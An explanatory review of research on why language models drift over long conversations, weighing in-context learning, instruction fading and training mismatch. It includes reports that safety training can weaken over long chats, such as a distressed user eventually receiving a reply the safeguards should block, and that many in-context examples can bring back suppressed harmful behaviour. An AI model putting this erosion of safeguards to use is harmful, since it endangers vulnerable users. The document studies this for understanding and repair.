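# In-context learning or context-length degradation: finding the cause of drift in long conversations

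## Drift in long conversations and why its cause is hard to see

Drift is a change in a language model's answer to the same question that comes from the earlier conversation. A chatbot may begin formal and end chatty, or refuse a request at first and grant it two hours later. Researchers have measured drift in stated opinions, assigned personas, obedience to instructions and safety behaviour, but its cause is much less settled. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 after ten rounds of debate, but described the underlying mechanisms as unclear.

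### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For English text, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

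The context window is all the text that the model can draw on when it writes a reply, including the reply itself. *Context windows*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, compares it to working memory. The largest windows of Anthropic's models hold a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. With each new user message, the model receives the earlier conversation again, including its own replies. The window also holds the results of any tools the model has used, such as a web search, and usually a system prompt, which is text that the chatbot's operator puts before the conversation to set the chatbot's general behaviour (for example, "Always reply in French"). A turn is one message from either side, and a round is a message plus the reply to it. The history is all the earlier messages from the user, the model and its tools.

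Models of this kind combine all that text through attention. For each new token, each of the model's attention heads divides a fixed total of attention weight among the tokens in the context and blends information from them in proportion to their weights.

None of this alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one chat to the next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drew a distinction between fine-tuning and in-context learning that the field still uses. Fine-tuning updates the weights, typically with thousands of labelled examples or more. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few examples of a task into the context for the model to continue from. The paper's model, GPT-3, had a window of only 2,048 tokens, enough for perhaps 10 to 100 examples, yet it picked up the pattern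 on many tasks. The paper left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it met in training, and the word "learning" is still ambiguous between the two.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to any use of earlier context to support later predictions, including working out what a pronoun refers to, playing a role and following an instruction. Under this definition, following a system prompt is also in-context learning, so "the model learned it from the context" describes both the formal assistant at the start of the chat and the chatty one at the end. An explanation of drift therefore has to make the narrower claim that the accumulated conversation acts as evidence, or as a set of examples to continue, and pulls the model away from the system prompt's instructions.

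### What counts as drift

In an invented example, a furniture shop runs an assistant whose system prompt tells it to write formally and give no opinions. A customer spends an afternoon planning a small flat with it, writing in slang, making jokes and repeatedly asking what it likes. At turn 2, the assistant lists the dimensions of two sofas and says that each has its merits. At turn 80, it calls the green sofa gorgeous and jokes that the grey one belongs in a dentist's waiting room.

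The two questions were different, and the later one may have invited a joke, so the change in the answers isn't necessarily drift. A proper comparison uses the same question both times. Let p(answer | question, no history) be the probability of an answer when the question comes straight after the system prompt, and p(answer | question, history) its probability when the same question comes after the conversation. Drift is the difference between the two. Geng and colleagues define a shift in belief the same way. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how a run of past verdicts affects a model's next judgement, applies the same idea by giving the model each test item with no history and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns.

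To track drift through a conversation without disturbing it, researchers put test questions, called probes, to copies of the conversation and then discard the copies. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) let two chatbots talk for eight rounds, then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed probe and scored the answer. For the furniture shop, the probe might be "Which is nicer, the oak table or the glass one?"

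One answer from each end of the chat would still prove little, because models do not give the same answer every time. Software usually picks each token partly at random. Answers vary even at "temperature 0", the setting at which it always takes the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent a model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together and so, very slightly, how it rounds its sums. Scores on whole test suites vary too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated identical evaluations ten times each, and the success rates ranged over 2.2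 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

So the experimenter has to ask the probe many times at both points. Suppose the shop's assistant offers an opinion in 2 of 100 tries with no history and in 61 of 100 at turn 80. That difference of 59 points has a standard error of about 5, so the drift is real. If the second figure were 6 in 100, the difference of 4 points would have a standard error of nearly 3 and could easily be chance. Results also vary between conversations. A hundred answers after a single chat give a precise estimate for that chat but little evidence about chats in general, which is why Li and colleagues averaged over 200 conversations.

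### Three explanations

Suppose, then, that the drift at the furniture shop is genuine. Why did it happen?

If in-context learning is the cause, the assistant changed because of what the conversation contained. Forty rounds of banter are good evidence of what sort of exchange this is and what the customer wants. The history also contains dozens of the assistant's own replies, which are examples of how "the assistant" talks in this conversation. A model that predicts text tends to continue in the same manner.

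According to the degradation explanation, the content of the conversation hardly matters. The instruction to be formal is a couple of sentences at the start of a growing text, and its influence shrinks as more tokens are added. An equally long, formal discussion of bus timetables would have weakened that influence just as much.

The distribution-shift explanation attributes drift to training. If the examples that taught the model to obey system prompts were mostly short, it was trained a lot on staying formal for three or four exchanges and very little on staying formal at turn 80. Its behaviour that late in a conversation depends on how its training on short conversations generalises.

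These explanations can all be true at once, and one effect can strengthen another. Suppose the instruction's influence weakens slightly and the model gives one flippant reply. That reply is now in the history, where it makes another flippant reply more likely. Researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more prone to a kind of output because its own earlier outputs contain it. In this example, degradation starts the drift and in-context learning causes most of it, so there may be no single cause. An experiment can still measure how much each contributes.

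### Why a curve of drift against length settles nothing

The obvious study is to put the probe at several points in the chat and plot the result. For the invented shop, with customer messages of about 50 tokens and replies of about 200, the record might look like this:

| Probe answered at turn | Earlier messages | Tokens between system prompt and probe | Casual customer messages | Chatty replies already in the history | Probes that drew an opinion |
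|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 20 | 18 | 2,250 | 9 | 2 | 11% |
| 40 | 38 | 4,750 | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| 80 | 78 | 9,750 | 39 | 27 | 61% |

Opinions increase with the number of turns, but they also increase with the total length of the context, the distance back to the system prompt (here almost the same as the total length), the amount of text that bears on the behaviour (the evidence dose), and the number of the assistant's own lapses. Supporters of the degradation explanation can point to the distance from the system prompt, supporters of the learning explanation to the evidence dose and the earlier lapses, and supporters of the distribution-shift explanation to the number of turns and the total length. All three explanations correctly predict the increase in opinions.

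More data of the same kind does not help. Ten thousand such chats would give a smoother curve with narrower error bars, but the same quantities would still have grown together in every one of them. Measurements taken inside the model have the same problem, because almost anything that changes with time in a drifting conversation will correlate with the drift. Li and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the system prompt fell from turn to turn in conversations where obedience was also falling, and they described this only as a co-occurrence.

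In real chats, some people write much longer messages than others, so context length and content are not perfectly correlated, and a statistical model can use this variation to help separate their effects. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behaviour by chatbots in real transcripts, fits a model with one term for the depth of the context and another for how often the assistant had already shown the same behaviour. This is better than a single curve of drift against length, but it can only adjust for quantities that were measured. Drift also does not always increase with length. In long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift already present at the first checkpoint and slightly smaller later on.

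Intervening is the stronger method, but it can also go wrong. An experimenter who suspects that the assistant's own replies cause drift might replace each one with a single word, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did with "Acknowledged" in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. This edit removes both the content and most of the length, so any improvement could come from either change. They therefore ran a second version, which repeated the placeholder until each replacement was as long as the original reply.

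### Why the cause matters

Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the instruction has lost its influence, the operator can repeat it close to the latest message. If the model is picking up bad habits from its earlier replies, it is better to rewrite or drop those replies, since a reminder would leave 27 examples of the opposite behavior in the context. If long conversations are unfamiliar to the model, the developer can train it on more of them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that five different reminder schemes all slowed the decline of an assigned persona.

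If the learning explanation is right, some drift may need no repair. A good shop assistant would notice that this customer likes to joke. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models ought to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the default tone and style may adapt to implicit cues from the user, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction and should not "quietly drift based on vibes". By that standard, the assistant's chattiness would be fine if the shop had expressed no preference, but the shop did express one, and a customer's slang is a weak reason to override it.

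In some cases, a model that did not drift would be dangerous. A question about medication doses is more worrying after an hour of despairing messages than on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to make the model consider earlier warning signs when it responds to a later request. On the company's tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. This intended change is drift by the definition above, because the history changes the answer to the same request.

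### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

The best-known acknowledgement of harmful drift also comes from OpenAI. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about ChatGPT users in acute distress, the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, a user who first brings up suicidal intent is rightly given a hotline number, but much later in a long exchange the same user may get a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

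The degradation explanation fits poorly, despite the word "degrade". Safety training is stored in the weights, which a chat does not change, so it cannot recede in the context as a system prompt can. Only its expression in the model's replies can weaken, and that describes drift without explaining it. The remark about common, short exchanges fits distribution shift better, because training is most likely to cover common exchanges. OpenAI conceded in its 2026 post on the Model Spec that no training process can cover every context in real use. The hotline example fits in-context learning just as well, because by the time the bad answer arrives, the history may hold hours of talk on one subject, with a long series of sympathetic replies that each conceded a little more. If anything, the wording fits distribution shift slightly better than the other explanations.

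Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. The company had built a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to make the model fail, and it put the reliability of its latest models in longer conversations at over 95%. So developers can reduce this kind of drift. The figure doesn't show the cause, though, because a retrained model could score that well by resisting the influence of its own earlier replies or just by training on more long conversations.

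## The learning explanation: conversation text as evidence

The learning explanation treats a conversation as evidence in the sense of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new information comes in. To predict the next word of a text, a model has to work out, in effect, what kind of text it is, including who is talking and how. Its training and the system prompt give it an initial leaning toward some answers, and each turn of the conversation shifts that leaning a little.

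For the furniture shop, let F be the hypothesis that the assistant in this conversation is formal and keeps its opinions to itself, and C the hypothesis that it is chatty and shares them. After n turns, the odds of C against F are:

P(C | history) / P(F | history) = P(C) / P(F) × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before the customer has written anything. Each L is the likelihood ratio for one turn. It is the probability of that turn, given the turns before it, in a conversation with a chatty assistant, divided by the same probability in a conversation with a formal one.

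Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is formal rather than chatty, and each contrary turn, such as a joke, is 1.2 times as likely from a chatty assistant as from a formal one. One such turn barely changes the odds. But the ratios multiply, and 1.2^38 is about 1,021, so 38 contrary turns bring the odds to roughly even.

| Contrary turns | Odds, formal to chatty | Probability of "chatty" |
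|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 162 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 26 to 1 | 4% |
| 30 | 4 to 1 | 19% |
| 38 | about even | 51% |
| 50 | 1 to 9 | 90% |
| 60 | 1 to 56 | 98% |

The behaviour seems to change very little for 20 turns and then flips over the next 30, although every turn carries the same weight. A much stronger instruction, with prior odds of a million to 1, would only delay the crossover from turn 38 to turn 76.

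A question about delivery times is equally likely with either kind of assistant, so its ratio is 1, and a thousand such turns would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. This is the sharpest difference from the degradation explanation, in which any text can cause drift. A stiffly formal exchange has a ratio below 1 and pushes the odds back towards F, so some long conversations should make the assistant more formal. Evidence also doesn't have to come from someone who is trying to persuade. Geng and colleagues distinguish context in which another agent argues with the model from context that the model gathers by reading, and both kinds can have ratios far from 1.

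The model's answers blend what the two assistants would say, weighted by these odds. If a formal assistant offers an opinion on 2% of probes and a chatty one on 90%, then at even odds the model will offer one on 46% of them.

### From synthetic documents to chat personas

A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), traces this reading to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). Their puzzle was that GPT-3 can read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and supply "Polish", though nobody trained it on lists of examples. They proposed that ordinary documents have a hidden theme, or concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model can predict such documents well only if it infers the concept from the opening lines, and it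 then does the same with a list of examples:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the same blend as before, over many concepts instead of two. With n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is its prior weight times exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, that relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. But lists of examples are unlike the documents a model is trained on, since no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved, for a simple kind of randomly generated text, that predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate if each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins destroy.

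"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" reports experiments on small models trained on 1,000 synthetic documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the models were trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions, and when the examples came from concepts absent from training. If chatbots are similar, a conversation can only bring out a character that the model learned from its training data.

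Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a curve that they could fit to data:

p(next example | n examples) = Σ ρₘPₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘPₘ^(Kn)

Here ρₘ is the prior probability of task m, Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to each example, and K is the amount of evidence in one example. With two tasks, the weights follow the posterior-odds formula above, with (P₁/P₂)^K as the likelihood ratio. Arora and colleagues tested the curve on small models trained on the same kind of synthetic text, fitting each candidate curve to its first 5% of points and forecasting the rest. The Bayesian curve had an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the best rival, a power law. It had no such advantage when they fitted the curves to all the data from seven real models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, against 0.160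 for a logistic curve (a generic S-shape), and most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. They therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

They fitted the Bayesian formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes it follow instructions. That training lowered the fitted prior of harmful behaviours, but with enough examples in the context the posterior still rose to its ceiling. If this is right, safety training of this kind makes a behaviour less likely at the start of a conversation but doesn't remove it, and enough turns showing the behaviour will bring it back. However, they discarded the last tenth of every context window because many of the models got worse there, which the formula does not predict.

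The closest fit so far comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 chat exchanges in which the assistant, asked whether it would say a certain statement, answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. Then they measured the probability that the next answer would match the persona. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. In some runs they also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its internal activations to push it towards the persona or away from it. Their equation for the odds o of the persona is:

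log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, a·m is the push from steering at strength m, and the last term is the evidence from N examples. With no steering and α = 0, this is the furniture-shop calculation, with b = −6.9 (minus the natural log of 1,000) and γ = 0.18 (the log of 1.2). An α above zero makes each further example count for less. Setting log o to zero gives the crossover point:

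N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

At an α of 0.2, the shop's crossover would move from 38 turns to 94.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to results at some steering strengths and used them to predict results at the others. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and crossover points at 0.97. The predicted probabilities were about as accurate for two other small models and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

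These numbers are impressive for so simple an equation, but the forecasts were for new steering strengths on the same personas, and the equation describes average behaviour with only two hypotheses. The exponent α is also a weak point. Under their assumed likelihood, an ideal Bayesian would count every example equally, and they added the discount because earlier studies had found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that. Some discount is reasonable, since the tenth joke from a known joker tells you little. But the curve would flatten in the same way if old examples lost influence as they receded, so α could partly reflect degradation rather than learning. Degradation alone can't produce the main result, however, because fading instructions wouldn't make a model give the narcissist's answer both on items where that answer is "yes" and on items where it is "no".

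### Three things called learning

"The model learned it from the conversation" can refer to at least three processes, and the same equation may fit all of them.

One way an assistant learns from a conversation is by inferring something about the user or the situation. Once it has concluded that a customer likes informality, that conclusion affects replies of every kind, even ones unlike anything in the history. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients reported symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a self-diagnosis, while the researchers repeatedly asked the model which sort of patient it was dealing with. By mid-conversation, the strongest of the seven models put about 80% probability on the right answer. But a model that is right about a user may still not adapt correctly. When the task was to predict a user's film ratings,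 the largest models identified the user's type better than the smallest did, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian answer.

A model can imitate surface patterns in a conversation without inferring anything about either speaker. If the last twelve replies opened with "Great question!", the thirteenth probably will too. Sentence length, emoji and layout are likely to carry over in the same way.

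Self-conditioning depends on the earlier text being the model's own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when the context contains their own earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning overlaps with the other two processes, because the assistant's earlier jokes can serve as evidence that it is a joker or merely as a pattern to copy.

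Samanta and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a model's own replies. They presented the same social disputes either as plain facts or through a simulated poster whom the model advised as the story came out. The models were less likely to find the poster at fault in conversation. Their own sympathetic replies may have caused this, but the simulated poster also reworded the facts, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

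Editing the furniture-shop history would be a better test, but each edit would have to keep the history the same length. The table gives the result expected from each edit if only one process were at work.

| Edit to the history | Inference about the customer | Imitation of surface patterns | Self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the banter with a plain statement that the customer enjoys jokes and opinions | Drift remains | Drift disappears | Drift disappears |
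| Make the assistant's replies formal, keep the customer's messages | Drift mostly remains | Drift weakens | Drift disappears |
| Make the customer's messages formal, keep the assistant's replies | Drift mostly disappears | Drift weakens | Drift remains |
| Present the banter as a quoted chat between two strangers | Drift disappears | Drift remains | Drift disappears |

### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

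Shuffling examples changes a model's answer, though it should not if their order carries no information. In the synthetic experiments of Xie and colleagues, accuracy varied by 10% to 40% between different orderings of the same four examples. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among identical neutral passages. In four models, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first.

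Models can also be biased toward recent evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models 100 flips of a coin that switched halfway from 75% heads to 25%. The models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, but a version that discounts older flips fitted better. Such discounting makes the learning explanation harder to distinguish from the degradation explanation, because a system prompt is old evidence too. But every later flip in this experiment was relevant, so it can't show whether irrelevant text would have had the same effect. Gupta and colleagues also found that telling a model how biased the coin was affected its predictions much less than showing it sample flips. The statement had little effect on models without instruction training. This suggests that a two-sentence system prompt may have less influence than 27 chatty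 replies.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a subtler requirement of Bayesian learning, called the martingale property. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips, then generates 100 more and takes them as input. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so if the model is Bayesian, its prediction must stay the same when averaged over many such runs. Most of the models passed with 25 generated flips, although GPT-4 failed in some cases, and failures were more frequent with 100. The paper concluded that these results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

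Their test also applies to self-conditioning, because an assistant's own replies are invented data too. Suppose the customer's messages carry no evidence and the software samples replies in proportion to the model's probabilities. A Bayesian assistant might then grow chattier in one conversation and stiffer in another, but its average tone over many conversations would not change. If the assistant's own replies make that average drift steadily in one direction, the model is learning from them in a way that violates Bayes' rule.

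Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and measure how much worse a model predicts the next item than an exact Bayesian would. After 256 coin flips, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for one Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 for another, where the outcome of a fair flip is worth one bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simple rule that copies past frequencies, especially when there were few examples. This is a good reply for coin flips, but nobody knows the correct posterior for an ordinary conversation.

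Newer models can follow Bayes' rule far more closely when they reason in writing before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented protein-classification problem with all the probabilities stated. The models strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments when they answered without reasoning, but came very close to the exact answer when they reasoned first. However, the researchers had asked for a posterior, so the result is little evidence that models silently calculate one during a conversation.

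So the exact version of the account is false for the models tested. The learning explanation can still be true, because it only requires that relevant text shift behaviour in the direction it points and that irrelevant text leave behaviour unchanged.

### Choosing the hypotheses afterwards

A more serious problem is that the account can fit any drift if someone picks the hypotheses and ratios after seeing the result. If the shop's assistant becomes chattier, they can say it inferred that the customer likes jokes, and if it becomes stiffer, that the customer is only joking out of politeness. An account that fits every outcome doesn't explain why a particular one happened. A good fit is only a partial defence, since a generic S-shaped curve fitted the data of Arora and colleagues just as well.

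The remedy is to measure the likelihood ratios before measuring the drift. An experimenter can have a language model compute the probability of one customer message under a formal system prompt and again under a chatty one, then divide one probability by the other. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a similar measurement of surprise, the negative logarithm of probability, for text that a model wrote while playing a role. The difference in total surprise between two prompts is a log-likelihood ratio. With the role in the prompt, surprise was low from the start. Under a mismatched prompt, it began higher and fell towards the same level as the text went on. The paper's speculative interpretation is that the model's posterior moved from the usual Assistant character to the role, but a model that was only picking up the role's vocabulary would produce a similar fall.

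At the shop, the prior odds would come from probes with no conversation history. If these odds were 1,000 to 1 and each contrary turn shifted them by a factor of 1.2 on average, the learning explanation would predict a crossover near the 38th contrary turn and no change after an equally long exchange about delivery times.

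## The degradation explanation: instructions lose influence as text accumulates

The degradation explanation predicts that even the exchange about delivery times would make the furniture shop's assistant less formal. According to this explanation, added text reduces instruction salience, which is how strongly an earlier instruction affects the model's current output. An experimenter can measure salience by deleting only the instruction and comparing the answers. Suppose that at the start of a chat, the assistant would offer an opinion on 35% of probes without the instruction and 2% with it, a difference of 33 points. If the rates after 10,000 tokens about delivery times were 35% without the instruction and 25% with it, the difference would have shrunk to 10 points.

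In this example, fading alone could raise the figure to at most 35%, the rate with no instruction, so the 61% at turn 80 would need some further cause. Falling salience also doesn't prove degradation, because on the Bayesian account the system prompt loses influence too, as contrary evidence outweighs it.

### The system prompt's share of attention

The usual argument for degradation starts from attention. For each token that the model writes, an attention head computes a score s for every token in the context. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

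aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

If the system prompt is the first P of the n tokens, its share of the head's attention is the sum of its weights:

π = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_P

Each new token adds a positive number to the denominator and nothing to the system prompt's part of the sum. When all the scores are equal, π is P/n. A 200-token instruction then gets 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token context, 2% at 10,000 tokens (about turn 80 at the shop) and 0.4% at 50,000.

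Real heads do not score all tokens equally. If exp(s) is x times as large for instruction tokens as for the rest, their share becomes Px / (Px + n − P). A score advantage of only 4.1 gives x = 62, and the same 200 tokens would then still get 20% of the attention at 50,000 tokens. Training can also change the scores. Li and colleagues compared Meta's LLaMA2-7B with its chat version and found that training on human feedback had increased the share of attention going to the system prompt. Dilution still pushes the instructions' share down as text accumulates, but we can infer little from the uniform case about how large this effect is in a trained model.

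Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved that the system prompt's share of attention is at most P·exp(Δ)/n, where P is the prompt's length in tokens, n is the context's length, and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, the share must therefore approach zero as the context grows, but the limit may rule out nothing until the context is very long. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, the typical gap was at least 17. With a gap of 17, the limit for a 200-token prompt stays above 100% until the context passes 4.8 billion tokens.

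Xiang also warns against treating attention weights as a measure of influence. Some tokens, often the first in the context, attract a lot of attention while carrying little information. Later tokens can also pick up information from the prompt and pass it on, so an instruction may affect the output through text that came after it.

### Eight rounds between two chatbots

Li and colleagues linked drift to attention in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Their experiment used two chatbots, both copies of one model, each with its own system prompt from a set of 100. The prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice behaviour and facts to remember. Each prompt came with a probe and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe was a question about what the model does in London as a tourist, and the score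 was a language detector's probability that the answer was in French.

LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 held to its instructions better but still lost 10%. The model under test also gradually took up its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. Fading cannot explain that. A model that loses hold of an instruction to speak French has no reason to become joyful as well, unless its partner's joyful messages are teaching it to. Part of this drift therefore looks like in-context learning. It is unlikely to be all of it, because Li and colleagues also tried leaving the partner's system prompt blank and ruled out the partner's instruction as the source of the drift. (Even then, eight rounds of ordinary English are hardly neutral text for a model that is supposed to answer in French.)

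To look for a mechanism, they tracked π, the share of attention that goes to the prompt, over 12 conversations in one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. If attention were uniform, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of it at 1,000 tokens of context and 16.7% after a 200-token reply. Instead, the share stayed almost level during each reply and dropped sharply between replies. Simple dilution does not predict this, since a token should count the same whoever wrote it.

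Li and colleagues explain the fall in attention geometrically. A model represents tokens as vectors, and the vectors for a system prompt lie within a narrow cone. They proved that, in a simplified transformer, the vectors for the model's own words stay close to that cone, while those for a user's words can point in new directions and widen it. If real models behave similarly, attention to the system prompt falls because the user adds unfamiliar text. The content of that text would therefore matter, and a user who wrote very much like the system prompt would cause a smaller fall.

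Their remedy, split-softmax, raises π to a power k between 0 and 1 and rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Strong interventions of this kind make a model worse at other things, so the researchers compared methods at equal losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Split-softmax kept LLaMA2-chat-70B at least as close to its instructions as two alternatives did. One repeated the system prompt before user messages, and the other amplified the prompt's effect on the model's predictions. At one level of MMLU loss, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repetition did better late.

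This does not show that lost attention caused the drift, because extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it. Xiang ran a more informative test in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, comparing a boost that grows with the context, to offset dilution, with a constant boost of the same average strength. Boosting tended to improve adherence in multi-turn conversations, but the growing boost did no better than the constant one. If dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have done better.

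Li and colleagues offered attention decay only as a hypothesis, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published two years later, still describes it as one. In their closing discussion, Li and colleagues say the fundamental cause is instead the mismatch between training on single exchanges and use in open-ended dialogue, which is the distribution-shift explanation.

### Dilution, distance and interference

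As an ordinary conversation grows, it simultaneously increases three things that can weaken an instruction's influence: dilution, distance and interference. Dilution is competition for a fixed total of attention, and every token visible to the model adds to it. Distance is the number of positions between the instruction and the point where the model must use it. Interference comes from text that resembles the relevant passage, or bears on the same question, and draws the model towards a wrong answer.

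Liu and colleagues (2023) found that models use evidence less well when it lies near the middle of the context than when it lies at either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". This effect is a poor explanation of why a system prompt would lose influence, because the prompt sits at the very beginning, where models use evidence better. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, cite Liu's work and that of Levy and colleagues (2024) as early evidence that a model's success depends on input length and on where the evidence lies.

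Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of length more thoroughly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two. The problems were school mathematics, general-knowledge questions, programming and a very simple task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds three of them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 points.

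Du and colleagues then removed the possible causes. They replaced the essays with spaces, which have almost no content that could interfere. They also masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. In a further version, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question.

| Filler | Dilution | Extra distance | Interference | Llama's loss of accuracy at 30,000 tokens |
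|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 points on general knowledge |
| Spaces between evidence and question | Yes | Yes | Very little | 7 points on mathematics, 48 on adding variables |
| Spaces before the evidence | Yes | No | Very little | Up to 20 points |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | No | Yes | No | 20 to 50 points, depending on the task |

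Dilution cannot explain the loss under masking. A masked token gets a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the softmax denominator, so the evidence and the question share all the attention, as they do in the short version. The only difference is that the question now sits 30,000 positions away from the evidence. The model's scores depend partly on the distance between tokens, so this gap may well shift them.

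When the spaces come first, the distance from evidence to question is the same as in the short problem, but accuracy still falls. Dilution could be responsible, and so could the oddity of 30,000 spaces in a row. The experiment shows that length reduces accuracy even without distracting content, but because no condition removed both dilution and distance, it doesn't show that length acts through a single mechanism. Du and colleagues link the masked result to earlier work that attributes the problem to a positional bias left over from training. If they are right, even the distance effect is partly distribution shift.

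Larger models of the time declined much less. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on mathematics with the spaces than without them.

### Distracting text

The broadest evidence for interference comes from *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a test of 18 models by Chroma, which works on retrieval and so has an interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text, asked a question about it and varied only the amount of text around it. Performance fell as the text grew. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they found no notable effect of the sentence's position.

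They then added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. All 18 models also did better, on average, when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. The amount of text was the same in both cases, so length cannot explain the difference.

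Hong and colleagues also tested chat histories, which are closer to the furniture shop example. They asked each model 306 questions, once with a full history averaging 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Most of the full history was unrelated to the question, and some of it seemed relevant but wasn't, so the comparison mixes all three forms of degradation.

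Interference doesn't fit neatly into the degradation explanation, because it depends on what the added text says. For an assistant told to be formal, forty casual messages act as distractors, much as the professor's advice does, but they are also evidence about how to behave. The direction of the drift distinguishes these two effects. An assistant that merely loses its instruction returns to its default manner, while one that learns from the history moves towards whatever the history contains.

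### Long contexts in 2026

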